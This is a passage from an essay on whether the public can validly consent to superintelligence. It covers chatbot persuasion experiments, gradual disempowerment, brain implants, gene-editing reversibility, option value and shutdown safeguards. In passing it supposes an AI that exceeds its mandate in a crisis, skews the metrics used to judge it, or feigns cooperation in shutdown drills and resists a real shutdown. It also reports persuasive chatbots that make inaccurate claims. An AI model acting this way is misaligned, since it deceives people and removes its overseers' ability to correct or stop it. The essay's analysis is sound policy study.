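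Rost's argument about the overseers is more convincing than his claim that an AI confined to humanly comprehensible reasoning would lose its advantage. That claim treats finding an answer and justifying it as the same task. A mathematician can check a proof that she could never have found, and an AI might similarly search for a policy in ways nobody can follow, then present a case for it that people can understand. His claim is stronger for policies whose results take forty years to appear, and for choices between values, where there may be no proof to check.

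Consent also doesn't require people to follow every later decision. A patient under general anesthetic can't follow her operation, but she agrees to it knowing roughly how long she will be under and that other people in the room will be watching. A public could similarly agree to let an AI run the electricity grid for five years while engineers counted the blackouts. But nobody could have seen a track record that justified letting an AI govern everything forever, even though that proposal is just as easy to understand. Rost also warns that a superintelligence could influence the measures people used to judge it.

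### Choosing in the middle of a race

Consent can be valid even when someone has no good options, as when a patient with cancer agrees to surgery. But people cannot rely on an agreement they obtained by creating the emergency. A surgeon who poisons a patient, for example, cannot rely on her agreement to buy the antidote from him.

An AI company that warns voters that a foreign rival will build superintelligence if they refuse has helped to create that threat, because its own progress is one of the rival's reasons to hurry. A government that never tried to negotiate a halt has also helped to create it. If the government tried sincerely and the rival refused, its citizens might reasonably approve building a superintelligence in self-defense. Their approval could excuse the government for building one, but it would not show that they wanted to live under it.

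The same pressure operates inside each country. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to firms that let AI decide, and states that rely on human officials and soldiers to fall behind states that don't. A manager who hands over decisions to keep her company in business has chosen freely in the legal sense, but that doesn't mean she wants an economy run by machines.

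An option to refuse is real only if refusing leads to a different result. If development would continue abroad after a No, both answers lead to superintelligence, and voters are only choosing who builds it. The main powers would therefore need an agreement to stop, ready to take effect, before the vote.

Talk of inevitability is a less visible way of weakening the option to refuse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, stresses that people act on their interpretation of events, and that acting on a false belief can make it true, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If enough people believe that nobody can stop superintelligence, few will try. A person who then tells a pollster that she accepts it may only be resigned to it. The pollster could find out by also asking whether she would prevent it if she could.

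Someone who sincerely believes the transition is inevitable does not coerce anyone by saying so. But if nobody can prevent the transition, public agreement cannot permit it, so an advocate who wants the public's permission has to admit that the public could refuse.

### How far a chatbot can move people

If AI companies' chatbots consult the public, as Landemore proposes, they may also change people's answers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The conversations moved agreement by about 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a group that had no such conversation.

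The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those initially opposed by 26.5. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Making many factual claims was what persuaded people, but accuracy fell. Nearly 30 percent of the claims in the most persuasive conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

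Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), a team with some of the same members, compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They analyzed 18,978 conversations from four experiments. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for weeks and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows the change in agreement compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

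| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false, and their sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how often it had done so.

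When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had all volunteered for paid studies, and perhaps few people would discuss policy with a chatbot for 15 minutes outside a study. Another reason for caution is that *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found a chatbot no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds.

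Even a temporary effect could decide a vote. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. If 30 percent of a population wanted superintelligence, 70 percent opposed it, and 48 percent of the opponents switched after one such conversation, support would rise to about 64 percent. This is only an illustration, because opinions on superintelligence may be firmer than opinions on the issues the debaters picked. The possibility of such a swing strengthens the case for holding two votes years apart, although the effect might never wear off for people who talk to the same chatbot every day.

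Telling people that they are talking to an AI does not protect them from hidden persuasion. European Union law has required this disclosure since August 2026. Just before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested an AI label on 1,500 British adults. A chatbot instructed to persuade them covertly moved opinion by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it. Nearly everyone already knew it was an AI. When the researchers also disclosed the chatbot's purpose and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

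Even a general warning can make chatbots less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present information selectively. This cut the change in opinion by about 48 percent without significantly lowering trust in AI generally. But about half the persuasive effect remained in both experiments, and people can rely on a label stating a chatbot's purpose only if the company writes it honestly.

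A good doctor may persuade a frightened patient to have an operation she needs, and the patient's consent still counts. Persuasion spoils consent if the persuader hides an interest in the answer or relies on false claims that the listener cannot detect. All these chatbots were instructed to persuade, and one instructed to interview people neutrally might influence them far less, but the public could not know which instructions it had. If companies use chatbots to consult people about superintelligence, outsiders should therefore see the instructions and check the claims in a sample of conversations. The organizers could also limit the chatbot's replies to human speed and length, though this would give people less information.

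Someone then has to summarize millions of answers. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, explain that every method of doing this builds in a choice about what counts as representative. Some programs, for instance, select statements endorsed by people who usually disagree with one another. On superintelligence, such a program might pick "AI should be safe" over "nobody should build it", even if most participants agreed with the second. Revel and Pénigaud would use AI summaries to help people see where they stand, and warn against treating them as binding decisions.

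### One implant at a time

Consent can also fail when every individual gives it properly. In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration let Neuralink begin its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that could support an application to sell the device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company had worked with just over 30 participants by then, and that the trial is for people with ALS, which progressively paralyzes them. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists other studies for people who cannot move or speak, and a planned one for people with severe vision loss.

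China is further along. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu, 2026) reports that in July a patient in Shanghai, whose hand function had been impaired since a car accident, received the first commercial implant of an approved device of this kind. By December, about 120 patients in China had lived with brain implants for more than a month, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*.

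Patients who receive brain implants have excellent reasons to agree to them. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed and was the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, can move a cursor by thought and has found work through the implant. Vance's *The Merge* tells Arbaugh's story and connects it with Musk's belief that humans and machines will merge, but Arbaugh agreed only to an operation on his own brain.

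Some invented numbers show how one could lead to the other. Suppose implants become safe for healthy people, and 45 percent of the population wants one. The other 55 percent would rather not, and each of them counts having an implant as a loss of 4. But employers and schools come to expect the abilities it gives, so going without costs 10 times the share of people who have one. A reluctant person therefore gets an implant when

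10*s* > 4, or *s* > 0.4,

where *s* is that share. At 45 percent, going without costs 4.5, so all the reluctant people give in. Each ends up 4 worse off than in a world without implants, and together they are a majority that could have voted to keep implants for patients. If only 35 percent had wanted one, going without would have cost 3.5 and nobody else would have followed.

No one in this story acts under a threat or misunderstands the surgery. The regulator also does its job, which is to judge whether an implant is safe and effective for the person who gets it, not how it affects people who refuse one. The figures from Neuralink and China cover fewer than 200 patients, so integration through implants is a long way off. Chatbots could produce the same pattern much sooner, because people can start relying on them without surgery.

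### A transfer with no date

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their civilization without any AI seizing power. Institutions now serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on human work. Roughly 60 percent of US national income pays for labor. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, institutions can prosper even if they do little of what people want.

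Each system would also weaken the others. A government could tax AI companies and support people who had lost their jobs, but those people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. This could happen even if every AI system faithfully followed its instructions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, notes that deferring to an AI is not in itself harmful. It connects this scenario with the danger that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even when the teams' work departs from human values.

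A handover like this has no single date on which to hold a referendum. Proper authorization of each step would not solve the problem, because legislatures would never have debated the handover as a whole. Rost points out that legislatures impressed by an AI's performance could vote to give it one new field after another, until little remained for them to decide. In a crisis, the AI might act beyond its mandate and receive approval afterward because it had succeeded.

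Jedlička objects that such accounts include feedback that worsens the risks but none that restrains them, and that they depict a society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have noticed what new technologies did to them and have organized against it. This is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth, and a large conflict over AI might even produce the moment of decision that gradual change lacks. But protest works partly because governments need the protesters, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to fade. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the outcome.

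Researchers have suggested measuring how much is delegated to AI, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised. A legislature could set a threshold for any of these measures, beyond which further delegation would stop until the public had voted. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, as voting ages are, but it would determine when the vote had to happen.

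### Learning to like it

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story as a model of adaptive preferences, which people form, usually without noticing, to fit what they can get. Amartya Sen cites a survey taken in Bengal soon after the famine of 1943, in which far fewer widows than widowers described their health as poor, although the widows were probably worse off.

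Suppose that ten years after an unauthorized handover, 90 percent of people say they are content. This would not count as consent, just as a patient's later gratitude is not consent to an operation the surgeon performed without asking. The AI might also have produced the contentment itself if it supplied most of what people read and watched. Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a power does not help to justify it if that power produced the acceptance.

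A contented citizen could answer that history also shaped our attachment to self-government. Kulveit and colleagues grant that culture shapes what people want, and that many earlier societies would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. The fact that people came to a preference by adapting to their circumstances is not enough to discredit it. People who become disabled often report that their lives are good, and it would be arrogant to tell them they are mistaken. Their reports are good evidence of how well they live, but they don't show that anyone was entitled to injure them.

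Satisfaction under AI rule would mean more if people chose to stay when they had a real alternative, such as a well-functioning country that still governed itself. Integration with AI makes even this test unreliable, because an implant might change what its owner values. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that we cannot know what some experiences will be like for us until we have them, and that we may judge them afterward by different values. This is a reason to let a few volunteers go first and to ask them, but not to treat their approval as settling the question for everyone else.

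### The changes nobody voted for

Most great social changes happened without authorization. Nobody held a referendum on the printing press or the internet. Industrialization made it nearly impossible for most people to live as their grandparents had, and cities were rebuilt around drivers, which made them worse for anyone who preferred to walk. Few people call the modern world illegitimate for this reason. The objection is that if drifting into a transition without authorization makes it wrong, then almost everything about how we live is wrong too.

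But we do not forgive all such changes. Between the mid-eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries, the British Parliament passed thousands of acts that turned common fields into private property. Most of the villagers who lost their grazing had no vote, and many people still regard enclosure as theft, although it was legal and raised farm output. Colonized peoples judge the changes that empires brought in the same way. They object that other people took away their power to decide, and they would still object if the empires had done it gradually.

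People kept that power after cars arrived, since legislatures can still tighten traffic laws and some cities now close streets to cars. People could have restricted cars much more severely and mostly chose not to, so their acceptance carries some weight, even though nobody asked them at the start.

The objection therefore succeeds against requiring the world's permission for each new chatbot or brain implant, but not against requiring it for a change that ends people's ability to respond, since we could infer nothing from their later silence. In a gradual handover, nobody may be able to identify the step that ends this ability until after it has happened, so a government that wants valid consent has to ask before most people see a need to refuse.

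## What reversibility would add

If a government asks people about superintelligence before it exists, they will know little about what they are approving. They could reasonably agree on weaker evidence if they knew they could change their minds later. A reversibility condition would give them this assurance by requiring that people be able to undo a step, or withdraw permission for it, after it is taken.

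Suppose the town that flooded a valley for its reservoir comes to regret it. The change is technically reversible if engineers can drain the water and the valley will recover. It is practically reversible if people can bear the consequences of draining it, which they may not be able to do if 100,000 of them now drink from the reservoir. It is politically reversible if somebody still has the power to order the draining. The council has lost that power if it sold the dam to a company on a 99-year contract.

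A change can be reversible in one of these senses and permanent in the others. A surgeon may be able to remove a brain implant in an afternoon, but that is little help to a worker who would lose her job without the implant. A company can switch off an AI model, but once hospitals and payment systems depend on it, switching it off could kill people. A government that relies on the model for policing and defense may be unable to act against it even if the switch still works.

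Reversibility lowers the agreement a proposal needs. In the extended version of Rae's model, a threshold of 90 percent is right if opponents would lose nine times as much as supporters would gain. If opponents could end the arrangement after five years, and this reduced their loss to twice the supporters' gain, two thirds would be enough. But reversibility does not give a group the right to decide for outsiders, so the town had no right to take the river from the village downstream, even for five years.

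### Undoing an edited gene

*Reversibility of genome editing*, from the German bioethics reference center DRZE, explains that doctors mostly cannot reverse an edit in the person who carries it, because the edit is usually in every cell. They might treat a harmful effect with gene therapy in the affected tissue. To avoid passing the edit to the next generation, a clinic could test embryos or edit the germline again.

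The stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler thinks talk of reversal gives false reassurance. In *You can’t retract a designer baby*, he argues that nobody could correct trillions of cells, and that trying might cause new damage. A reader replied that if an edit to BRCA1, a gene that affects cancer risk, went wrong, doctors could prevent most of the harm by correcting only the breast and ovarian tissue. Another reader objected that a single uncorrected cell can start a cancer. Partial correction is therefore more promising for diseases in which a mixture of healthy and faulty cells is good enough.

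Reversal is easier between generations. A person with one edited copy of a gene passes it to about half of her embryos, so a clinic can choose an embryo without it. A person with two edited copies passes one to every embryo, so only further editing would remove it. This problem is realistic, since most of the cells Egli's team examined in its main PCSK9 experiment had the edit in both copies. A second edit could also produce another mosaic embryo, and Zimmer reports that the laboratory will work on mosaicism next. A second edit would also restore only the sequence the first one changed, so any damage the first had done elsewhere in the DNA would remain.

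A family can remove an edit if it knows about the edit, wants to remove it and can pay for fertility treatment. To remove an edit from the whole population, a government would have to force carriers to use such treatment or stop them from having children, which Knoepfler calls "reproductive quarantine". The edit is technically reversible across generations, but no government should have the power to make sure that people reverse it.

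In November 2026 the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued that emerging molecular mechanisms for reversing edits fundamentally challenge the long-standing ethical prohibition on heritable editing (*Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical*, 2026). They had already defended germline therapy in *Germline gene therapy is compatible with human dignity* (2017), where they wrote that eugenics should not "hold hostage" research into cures.

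If such mechanisms work, the argument answers anyone whose main objection is permanence, which was one of the summit committee's reasons for caution in 2015. An edit that a grown child could switch off would also partly answer Habermas's worry that she cannot argue with her genes, although switching it off would not undo the gene's earlier effects on her development. But many opponents have other objections. A text from PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, calls the push toward clinical use unacceptable "now and in the future" on ethical and human rights grounds. Someone who holds that view would reject a reversible edit too.

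The reversibility of a new technique is also easy to overestimate. Some newer tools change the chemical marks that control a gene without changing its sequence, so scientists often describe them as milder. *Beyond Permanent Genome Editing*, a 2026 review of such treatments for patients, distinguishes whether the tool has left the body, whether the body has returned to its earlier state, and whether doctors can interrupt or counteract the treatment without unacceptable harm. A tool may be gone within days while the marks it made persist through cell division. Most of the people interviewed for *Visions, expectations, and reservations in epigenetic editing* were unsure how reversible these changes are, and some doubted that reversibility was desirable. If an edit against a disease wears off, the disease may come back.

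The same distinction applies to AI. Switching off a system removes the tool but does not bring back the offices, skills and habits it replaced.

### Following people who never enrolled

People can only undo a harm they have noticed, and an edited gene may cause its first symptoms in a grandchild. The philosopher Bryan Cwik raised this problem in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2017. BioEdge's *NEJM debates repairing human germlines* reports his argument that researchers would need medical data on entire families for decades. They would have to examine children and grandchildren who never agreed to join a study, including some who might not know an ancestor was edited. *Human germline genome editing is illegal in Canada* quotes his warning that monitoring could expose descendants to "potential abuse, exploitation, and psychological harms".

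Parents can enroll a child in a study, but they cannot commit her to staying in it as an adult. In most long-term studies she could leave without any new risk, because the researchers had only been observing her. An edited woman who leaves still carries a risk that the experiment created. If the researchers respect her wishes and lose touch, they cannot warn her when another family falls ill, but secretly keeping track of her so that they can warn her would ignore her refusal.

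Suppose a woman has one edited copy of a gene, and she and all her descendants have two children each. Within three generations she has 14 descendants. About three of them carry the edit, and researchers may have to contact all 14 to find the carriers. If researchers lose touch with a fifth of the family at each generation, and can reach children only through their parents, they will reach only about half of the great-grandchildren.

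The loss may be greater than one fifth. *Initial heritable genome editing* describes the record of earlier fertility studies as discouraging, because some parents refused monitoring for their child, some withdrew their consent, and others moved away. It predicts that families will lose interest fastest when their children seem healthy, although a late effect would be unexpected in those families.

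One solution is to make monitoring compulsory. *Human Germline CRISPR-Cas Modification* proposed 15 years of clinical trials followed by mandatory surveillance over several generations. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines instead required scientists to commit to monitoring edited people for life, according to *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*. The country's research ethics council withdrew the whole section on heritable editing in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a new consultation began in Pretoria in October 2026. A duty on researchers is easier to defend than one on their subjects, but researchers can't fulfil it if a subject declines monitoring.

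The geneticist George Church answered Cwik in the same issue of the journal. He pointed out that we already leave our descendants education, houses and a world without certain diseases, all without asking them. The end of smallpox would pass Habermas's test, since practically anyone would want it. But unlike germline editing, eradicating smallpox doesn't require testing a family's blood for three generations to find out whether it was a mistake.

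A handover to AI would affect everyone's descendants, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. If the AI also collected the statistics, people would be relying on it to report its own failures.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed why permanence should affect a decision even for someone who does not mind risk. If a person can learn more by waiting, making an irreversible choice now gives up the chance to use what she would have learned. Arrow and Fisher wrote about undeveloped natural land, whose owner can wait and build next year but cannot get the wilderness back after building. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value."

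A hypothetical project yields +100 with probability 0.8 and −200 with probability 0.2. Waiting forfeits a tenth of whatever the project would have yielded.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 | 40 |
| Wait, learn the truth, and act only if it is good | 0.8 × 90 | 72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and go ahead anyway | 0.9 × 40 | 36 |
| Go ahead now, with failure reversible for a loss of 20 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 | 76 |

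Going ahead now is worth 40. Waiting subtracts 4 through delay but adds 36 through information, for a total of 72. A worse failure strengthens the case for waiting. If failure meant a loss of 2,000 instead of 200, going ahead now would be worth −320, while waiting and learning would still be worth 72, because someone who knows that the project will fail does not start it.

When failure is reversible for a loss of 20, going ahead is slightly better than waiting. People can then learn by trying, which is how they treat most new technology. But this depends on the reversal working. If it succeeds with probability *r*, and otherwise the full loss of 200 remains, going ahead is worth

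80 − 0.2 × [20*r* + 200(1 − *r*)] = 40 + 36*r*.

That exceeds 72 only if *r* is more than 8/9, so an off switch that works four times out of five would not be reliable enough to justify starting now.

### What a moratorium has to produce

If nobody learns anything during a moratorium, waiting is worth 36, less than the 40 from going ahead at once. But if there is a probability *q* that the truth comes out during the delay, and people go ahead anyway when it doesn't, waiting is worth 36 + 36*q*, which is more than 40 if *q* exceeds one in nine. If the delay reduced the project's value by 30 percent instead of 10, *q* would have to exceed 43 percent. If it reduced the value by half, waiting would be no better than going ahead at once, even if the truth were certain to come out.

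By this standard, the ten-year moratorium that three gene therapy organizations proposed in 2025 is a promise to learn something (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Smith and Hunt want to wait at least that long, partly because safety is unproven and the ethics are unresolved. Laboratory research can keep reducing the uncertainty about safety, but time alone will not settle the ethics, so a government that wants an answer has to fund public discussion and appoint someone to report what people concluded.

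How a moratorium ends also matters. The 2019 call for a moratorium combined a fixed period with conditions that a country would then have to meet. *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system* lists public notice, international discussion and a transparent evaluation among them. A commentary in Medical Xpress (2019) objected that a five-year moratorium could suggest that existing bans, none of which had a time limit, would expire too. If a ban lapses on a set date, the activity becomes legal even if nobody has learned anything, but a ban that lasts until a vague condition is met may never end. A better rule would keep the ban in force after the date unless a legislature voted to lift it, and would require the legislature to hold that vote.

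Option value supports a ban on superintelligence less strongly than it supports one on embryo editing, because nobody can study a superintelligence before it exists. During a ban, people could still learn how to inspect AI systems and how to check that other countries were keeping to the agreement. They could also learn what the public wanted, which does not depend on building anything.

The calculation also leaves out who bears the loss. A developer might expect to receive most of the +100 and share the −200 with eight billion others. A decision-maker can use option value to judge when to act, but not to establish a right to decide.

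### Permission in stages

A legislature could take a course between a ban and a permanent handover by permitting one limited use, looking at the results, and then deciding about the next. Britain even required separate approval for each patient who wanted mitochondrial donation. A city might let an AI system control its traffic lights for a year before a country let one run its electricity grid. Each permission would name the system, its powers and the results that would end the trial.

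Delegating power to AI in stages works if an early failure is survivable and shows what a later one would be like. AI may not meet the second condition. A system that controls traffic lights has little to gain from disobedience, so its good behavior there is weak evidence of what it would do with an army. The stages can also add up to a gradual loss of control that nobody votes on. Someone would therefore have to keep a public record of everything already delegated, and legislators should vote on the new total as well as the new step.

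An expiry date would end each permission unless the legislature renewed it, so supporters would have to win a vote to keep it. Suppose granting, renewing or repealing an AI's mandate takes two thirds of a parliament, and support has fallen to half. The mandate would lapse on its expiry date because its supporters could not renew it, whereas a mandate with no expiry date would continue because its opponents could not repeal it.

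Legislatures have put expiry dates on dangerous powers before. From 1689, the English Parliament let officers punish mutiny and desertion for only about a year at a time. This worked because a king who wanted a disciplined army had to keep calling Parliament to renew the law. Expiry dates were less effective in the United States, where Congress put them on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 but made 14 of those powers permanent in 2006. Legislators tend to renew powers they have come to depend on, and they would probably depend on a capable AI much more.

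### Keeping the means to stop

A legal right to switch off an AI is worth little if nobody has tried to use it. A serious shutdown rule would name the person who can give the order and the engineers who must carry it out, and would let them communicate without using the AI. They would also need a way to confirm that every copy had stopped, and they would have to practice shutting down working systems, perhaps one region at a time.

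OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were a limited test, because the company stopped training and evaluation, not a service that hospitals needed. Drills on a working service would be expensive and might hurt people. But if a government does not dare to run its hospitals without the AI for one day, the arrangement is no longer reversible in practice. It is better to discover this in a drill than in an emergency. Drills cannot show that an AI would accept a real shutdown, since a system that recognized the drill could cooperate and later resist the real one.

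Reversal also requires that people can still do the work the AI was doing. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centers found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before they began using AI to help spot them. Some months after they started, they found growths in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the drop, but it suggests that skills can fade quickly.

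Some institutions already work to preserve old skills. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite positioning. The US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines in 2013 to encourage pilots to fly by hand. A country that delegated government to AI would need officials who could still draft a budget, judges who decided some cases unaided, and separate computer systems that could run essential services. These would look wasteful as long as nothing went wrong, so the law would have to require them.

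These safeguards work for an AI that does not resist. A superintelligence that wanted to stay in power might be able to defeat the shutdown order, the engineers and the spare systems combined. Until someone can show otherwise, people deciding whether to build one should assume the choice is permanent.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose putting off permanent choices for much longer. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and then spend a long period working out what kind of future would be best, before committing itself to one. He calls this period the long reflection and guesses that it would be worth spending centuries on. Ordinary life and most progress would continue meanwhile. MacAskill develops the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

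The proposal for a long reflection applies option value to the whole species. If humanity lasts for millions of years, a delay of a few centuries sacrifices a tiny part of what the future could contain, while a mistaken permanent choice could ruin nearly all of it. The delay would also give people born later a say, although the generation that finally decided would still be choosing for its descendants.

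MacAskill recognizes a paradox in the idea. To keep the future open, people would have to lock in some institutions that stop anyone from closing it, and those institutions might be mistaken. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that only something like a world government could stop everyone from making large changes for so long, and that it might never give up its power. This is a serious objection to enforcing a long reflection for centuries, but a weaker one to a shorter agreement that covers only superintelligence.

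In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord said he thought a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China were both possible. He also thought transformative AI was probably about a decade away. If so, governments would have to start protecting the time for reflection well before that reflection was complete.

### People who die waiting

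A delay of centuries is short for humanity, but everyone alive today would die before it ended. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers the question from their point of view. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Refusing it is not safe, because about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and aging that kill most of them.

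His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it succeeds, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 0.97.

Even a gain of only 20 years would justify a risk of up to one third.

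Bostrom then assumes that safety improves over time, so waiting lowers the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. In most of his cases the best delay is between nothing and a few years. If safety improves quickly, a long wait is unnecessary. If it improves slowly, waiting longer gains too little, for the same reason that waiting without learning was worth only 36 in the earlier example. The longest delays are best when progress is fairly slow but still worth having. If the danger is extreme and safety research achieves almost nothing, the best choice in the model is never to launch. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the best delay, because 1,400 years of life then count for less.

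Roughly 170,000 people die each day. If a superintelligence would have prevented every death from its first day, delaying it by a year would mean about 62 million more deaths, or 0.8 percent of humanity. Counting only people alive now, the delay would still be worthwhile if safety research during that year lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Many people who want a ban believe that a year of careful work would lower it by more than that, but nobody has a reliable way to measure the reduction.

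In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of existing people, though he stresses in the forum version that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and counting those generations would favor much more caution. In the discussion of the paper, a reader added that people want things a count of life-years misses, such as a world that does not end or one they can understand. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

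Averaging also makes the simple model treat a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to certainly killing 97 percent of people and giving the rest 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second bargain on other people's behalf. People would also disagree about the first. If success added 20 years to every life, no single launch date would suit both someone with ten years left, who could gain from a risk of up to 67 percent, and a child with 70 years left, who should refuse anything above 22 percent.

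Heart patients can differ in this way without harming one another because each decides about their own operation, whereas Bostrom's operation would be performed on everyone at once, including people who had refused it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. A developer who hopes to live for centuries is therefore a poor judge of how much risk everyone else should take.

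Delay still harms people, especially those who are old or ill. They lose the whole benefit, even if the average loss from waiting is only a tenth. Anyone who asks them to wait owes them faster progress on the medicine that ordinary research and limited AI tools can deliver.

Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom favors developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before using it fully. The pause would have high option value because people could examine the actual system before deciding. But he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. It would also be a bad time to first ask for the public's consent, because the system would already exist, and its builders or anyone who stole it could ignore a refusal.
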